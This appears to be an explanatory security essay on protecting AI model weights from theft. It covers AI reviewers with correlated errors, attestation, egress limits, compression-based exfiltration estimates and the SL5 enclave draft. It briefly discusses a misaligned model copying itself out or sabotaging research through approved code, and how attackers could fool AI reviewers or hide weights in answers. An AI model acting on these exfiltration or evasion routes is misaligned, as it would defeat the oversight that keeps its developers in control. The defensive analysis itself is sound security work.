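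Bob can't read hundreds of requests a day, and if agents make most of them, somebody will suggest that an AI should do his job. There is a decent case for this, because an AI reviewer can compare every request with the company's records and give the last request of the day the same attention as the first. It could easily have found the contractor's new permission on cluster 7, which Alice's phone didn't show her.

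If a company uses two or three copies of one AI model as reviewers for safety, they share the same weights and blind spots, so a false justification that gets past one will often get past the others. Their answers vary randomly, but only a little. It follows from He and Yu's result that adding more copies does not help if the same misleading input reaches them all.

Let q be the chance that a reviewer passes a bad request and ρ the correlation between two reviewers' mistakes. Then

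P(both pass it) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each reviewer passes 10% of bad requests (q = 10%), two independent reviewers would both pass 1% of them. That figure rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if their errors are perfectly correlated, in which case the second reviewer adds no protection.

Models from different developers aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give a third. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and architectures.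 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, which is a problem if a model reviews requests from agents.

Both studies tested older models on question answering, so they don't show how often two current models would approve the same theft. But they make it hard to defend the assumption that models from different developers make mistakes independently.

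An attacker who can use the reviewer's model elsewhere can rehearse, which he can't do with Bob. He can test and revise a justification on his own copy as many times as he needs, then submit only the version that works, so the company never sees the failures. It can make this harder by keeping the reviewer's instructions secret and giving the reviewer internal records that the attacker doesn't have. Whoever administers the reviewer can also change those instructions, so the company needs to watch that person as closely as the gate's administrator.

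The safer arrangement is to let the AI refuse a request but not approve one in Bob's place. Suppose Bob approves 5% of bad requests and the AI approves 10%. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of bad requests get through. That would rise to 10% if the AI replaced Bob, or if Bob came to trust the AI and approved every request it didn't object to. Bob should therefore record his decision before the gate shows him the AI's.

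## Which actions the check can guard, and what must guard the rest

Servers start most reads of model weights automatically, without a person asking for access. While customers use a model, its weights sit in the memory of many inference servers, the machines that compute its answers. If one of these servers crashes, it restarts and reloads the weights by itself. During training, other servers write new checkpoints and read old ones all day. If each of these reads had to wait for Alice to log in at Microsoft and GitLab, the company couldn't run the model.

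### How machines prove what they are

Companies therefore give programs their own identities. A workload identity is a certificate or token, usually short-lived, that names a program instead of a person. When an inference server starts, a service in the data centre checks which machine has started which program and issues a certificate, perhaps for an hour. The storage system checks the certificate and sends the weights. Alice's identity providers play no part, so the number of providers she needs to log in doesn't affect how the server gets the weights.

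Anyone who takes over a program also gets its identity. Hardware attestation lets the company check the software as well as the identity. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote system can compare this measurement with the expected one before sending anything secret. On a server with current Nvidia chips, it checks two statements, one about the virtual machine from an Intel processor and one about the graphics chip from Nvidia.

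Each manufacturer vouches for a different part of the computer, and the weights pass through both parts. An attacker who could forge either manufacturer's statement could therefore substitute his own hardware or software for that part. Requiring both statements doesn't give the same protection as requiring two identity providers to vouch for Alice, where an attacker would have to defeat both.

The share holders in the divided-key design could require attestation instead of Alice's tokens, and release their shares only to a server running approved software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, which covers designs of this kind, lists attestation of the running program and restricted operator access among the guarantees a service provider should give. The hardware that provides attestation can also keep the host machine's administrator from reading a running model's memory, which dividing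 the key could not do.

This protection has limits. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights are unencrypted in the graphics chip's own memory, guarded only by access control, because decrypting them at every step would slow the chip too much. Thiergart and colleagues note that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software has a flaw.

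### Routes that avoid any login

An attacker who finds a serious flaw in the inference software may be able to run his code on a server that has already passed attestation and has the weights in memory. He then has to get the weights out. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who hides them in ordinary answers to customers. His accounts look to the company like those of paying users.

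A compromised supplier can get malicious code into the server before the server starts. Anthropic counts software libraries, development tools and cloud providers among the suppliers an attacker might go through. If the code arrives in a library that the company builds into its own software, the company will approve and sign the result, and attestation will confirm that the server is running what the company approved.

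Someone with physical access can remove a disk or tamper with a chip. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without its key, but it protects less against someone who can probe a running machine. Weights outside the data centre are easier to reach. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

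Let w be the cost of the cheapest route that needs no login. The cost formula becomes

C(k) = min(c₁ + … + cₖ, s, w)

If w is 15 in the invented prices, requiring a second provider raises the cost of an attack from 10 to 15, and requiring a third does not raise it further. RAND lists 19 controls for model weights, and only a handful concern who may access the files. The rest include encrypting the weights in hardware, isolating the storage, patching software and posting guards.

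### Which operator commands suit the check

The check can work only where a person gives a command. How well it suits a command depends on how often staff need that command, how long they can wait, and whether the company can undo a mistake. Companies don't publish these figures, so the frequencies and delays below are rough guesses.

| Action | How often | Delay it tolerates | Can the company undo it? |
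|---|---|---|---|
| Export weights from the protected network | A few times a year | Days | No |
| Add somebody to the access list | Weekly | A day | The entry, yes; a theft in the meantime, no |
| Switch off logs or monitoring | Weekly, for maintenance | Minutes in an outage | The setting, yes; the missing records, no |
| Run a model with reduced safeguards | Daily for tests, monthly for customers | Hours for tests, days for customers | The setting, yes; answers already given, no |

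**Exporting weights** is the action that suits the check best. If a company makes ten exports a year, and two people each spend five minutes logging in at three providers for each one, the total is 100 minutes a year. Waiting for a provider to recover from an outage also does little harm. But a backup or a debugging snapshot can produce the same file as an export, so if only the export command requires the check, a thief will use one of the others. The company should therefore put the check on the decryption key, so that nobody can make a readable copy without passing it.

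**Changing the access policy** is nearly as good a fit, provided that one person can still remove a suspect immediately, while a new colleague can wait a day for access. Where the policy is stored as code, a change takes effect when somebody merges it, so the check belongs at the merge. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to the repositories that hold its weights and security infrastructure, and extra reviews for some of them. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. Adding an approver shouldn't count as routine, even if it changes only one line.

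Personnel software, which acts under a machine identity, can also change the policy without a login. It does this if it automatically adds new engineers to a group that can reach the weights. A company could let such software remove people from the group but not add them.

**Switching off logs or monitoring** is a poor fit for the check. The logging system may be causing an outage, for example by filling a disk, and an engineer may have only minutes to stop it. If an identity provider is down at the same time, the check will block the repair, and staff will want a way around it. Also, an attacker who can crash the logging program may not need the command that switches it off.

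It is better to send a copy of every record to a separate system that the operator can't change, and to have the gate refuse new exports whenever the copies stop arriving. An attacker who disables monitoring then also blocks the official way of copying the weights. The company shouldn't apply this rule to its inference servers, because a logging fault would cut off every customer.

**Running a model with reduced safeguards** covers cases too varied for one rule. Researchers who test dangerous capabilities need such models constantly, and if each test required several logins and a colleague's approval, the colleague would soon stop reading the requests. Access for outside customers is rarer. Anthropic lets vetted organizations apply for exemptions from some of its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous answers. It could easily require a several-provider check and a second person's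 approval before granting an exemption.

But a safeguard can also be missing without anyone switching it off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If a team mistakenly leaves a filter out of a new system, there is no command for the gate to check. To find such gaps, a company could send harmless test prompts to every running copy of a model each day and see whether the filter responds. Exemptions should also expire automatically.

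### Limiting how fast weights can leave

An egress limit still works after an attacker has passed or avoided every login. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company wants to make the limits low enough that it would be very hard to finish stealing the weights before somebody noticed. To set up the controls, it also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection of other attacks.

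A hypothetical one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take about nine days to copy out at 10 megabits per second. This is an upper estimate, because a thief can compress the weights first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a thief could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller if he is willing to repair the model with some extra training afterwards.

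| Limit | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |

The evidence is better for the middle column than for the last. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights 16-fold and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard test. For the highest ratios, they relied more on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which is bad for frontier developers.

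The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance p of detection, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 10%, the nine-day theft succeeds 38% of the time and the 14-hour theft 94% of the time. A company that sets its limit by the model's uncompressed size would badly overestimate its protection.

A lab can't simply lower the limit on outgoing data, because customers' answers have to leave too. Ten megabits per second is 108 GB a day, while Rinberg and colleagues say that inference providers often handle hundreds of gigabytes a day. Text compresses better than weights do, so compressing the answers would allow a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which writes the full text and queries the stronger model only with questions that have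 very short answers.

The limit also has to apply to the whole data centre, because a limit on each server alone would be nearly useless. Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For the one-terabyte model, each server would have to send 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at 10 megabits per second.

Their own defence targets weights hidden in answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, using a seed, a starting number that the company can record. A separate, trusted server can rerun the model with the same seed and compare the results. Small differences are normal because the hardware doesn't calculate identically every time, but hiding data requires larger ones. On an open model with 30 billion weights, this check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, making the theft more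 than 200 times slower.

If the weights could leave only through the model's answers, the method would lengthen the time needed to steal them from nine days to about five years. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut that to about four months, and 100-fold compression to under three weeks. These figures are rough because both sets of tests used models much smaller than frontier ones. The method also requires the checking server to remain uncompromised even if the inference servers are compromised.

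If someone steals the weights anyway, a forensic watermark (a pattern hidden in the weights) can help the owner prove where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues found this method cheap and fairly robust. It may deter a company that wants to sell the stolen model openly, but probably not a government that runs it in secret.

### The architecture of the SL5 draft

Anthropic says it may eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and regards egress limits as a step towards them. In the SL5 draft of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues describe one possible design, with two boundaries around the weights. The outer boundary surrounds the air-gapped network, where staff and AI models do their research. Inside it, a second boundary isolates the weight enclaves, smaller networks that contain every system with direct access to the most capable models, including the systems used for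 training and inference.

Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network connection to any other. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Anything too large for this limit has to travel on encrypted disks, so the staff who carry and handle them need supervision as well. The draft assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and requires other controls where this isn't true. To save bandwidth, a company could remove a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its final answer.

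Only code that has passed testing and carries the company's signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Alice couldn't copy checkpoint 41 by typing a command in a terminal. She would first have to get a copying program tested and signed, which makes code signing the step to protect. Signing happens before the program reaches the weights, can usually wait a few hours, and requires a person to take responsibility, so a several-provider check could be more useful there than on the servers.

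Signed code can still be unsafe. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker extracts data by combining operations that the company has authorized individually. They say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Chip makers need years to add such features, so the draft concentrates on measures that take a long time to prepare.

The draft does require independent suppliers for traffic between buildings, which must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer. Each device encrypts the same traffic, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. This provides the independence that a check with several identity providers aims for, and there is no shared user who could reset one device through the other. An attacker could still defeat both devices by exploiting a weakness in an algorithm they share.

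The draft says it has no measures specific to misaligned AI models, but its bandwidth cap also applies to a model that tries to copy itself out. However, a model can sabotage research without exporting anything, and if it writes code that people then test and sign, that code enters the enclave with approval. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists weight security, sandboxing and code review among the measures that can block harmful actions by the company's own models. Thiergart doesn't think any system could contain a superhuman AI indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment could gain time.

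The March draft seems to be the current version of the standard. A working copy by Thiergart and colleagues, updated on 4 June 2026, is still version 0.1.

A network with no outside connection can't serve the public. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes data centers that connect to the outside through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology. But the software would be fixed and the connections limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

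### How the controls compare

The table below shows how each control, used alone, affects an attempt to take checkpoint 41 out of the protected network. It assumes that the several-provider check requires at least two unconnected accounts, Alice and Bob use the same identity providers, and the company has registered their hardware keys itself. The egress limit covers all network traffic, including approved exports. "Slows" means that the attacker needs more time, luck or help. An egress limit can only slow an attack, and its value depends on somebody watching the traffic, but it is the only one of the four controls that affects an attack through a server.

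| Attacker | Several-provider check | Two-person authorization | Presence check | Egress limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with one stolen account | Stops: he lacks a second token | Slows: he must deceive Bob | Stops: he lacks Alice's key | Slows: the copy takes hours or days |
| Breached provider | Stops: it can't sign for the others | Does nothing: it can forge Bob's login too | Stops: it can't replace the registered key | Slows: forged logins don't raise the cap |
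| Compromised laptop | Does nothing: every login passes through it | Slows: Bob may question the request | Slows: it must wait for a mistaken touch | Slows: the cap is outside the laptop |
| Sophisticated insider | Does nothing: she owns every account | Slows: she must fool or recruit Bob | Does nothing: she touches her own key | Slows: but she could carry out a disk |
| Agent in an open session | Does nothing: providers accept the session | Slows: Bob may question the request | Slows: it needs Alice's touch | Slows: the cap applies to software too |
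| Server-side flaw | Does nothing: nobody logs in | Does nothing: Bob sees no request | Does nothing: no step needs a touch | Slows: the weights still have to leave |
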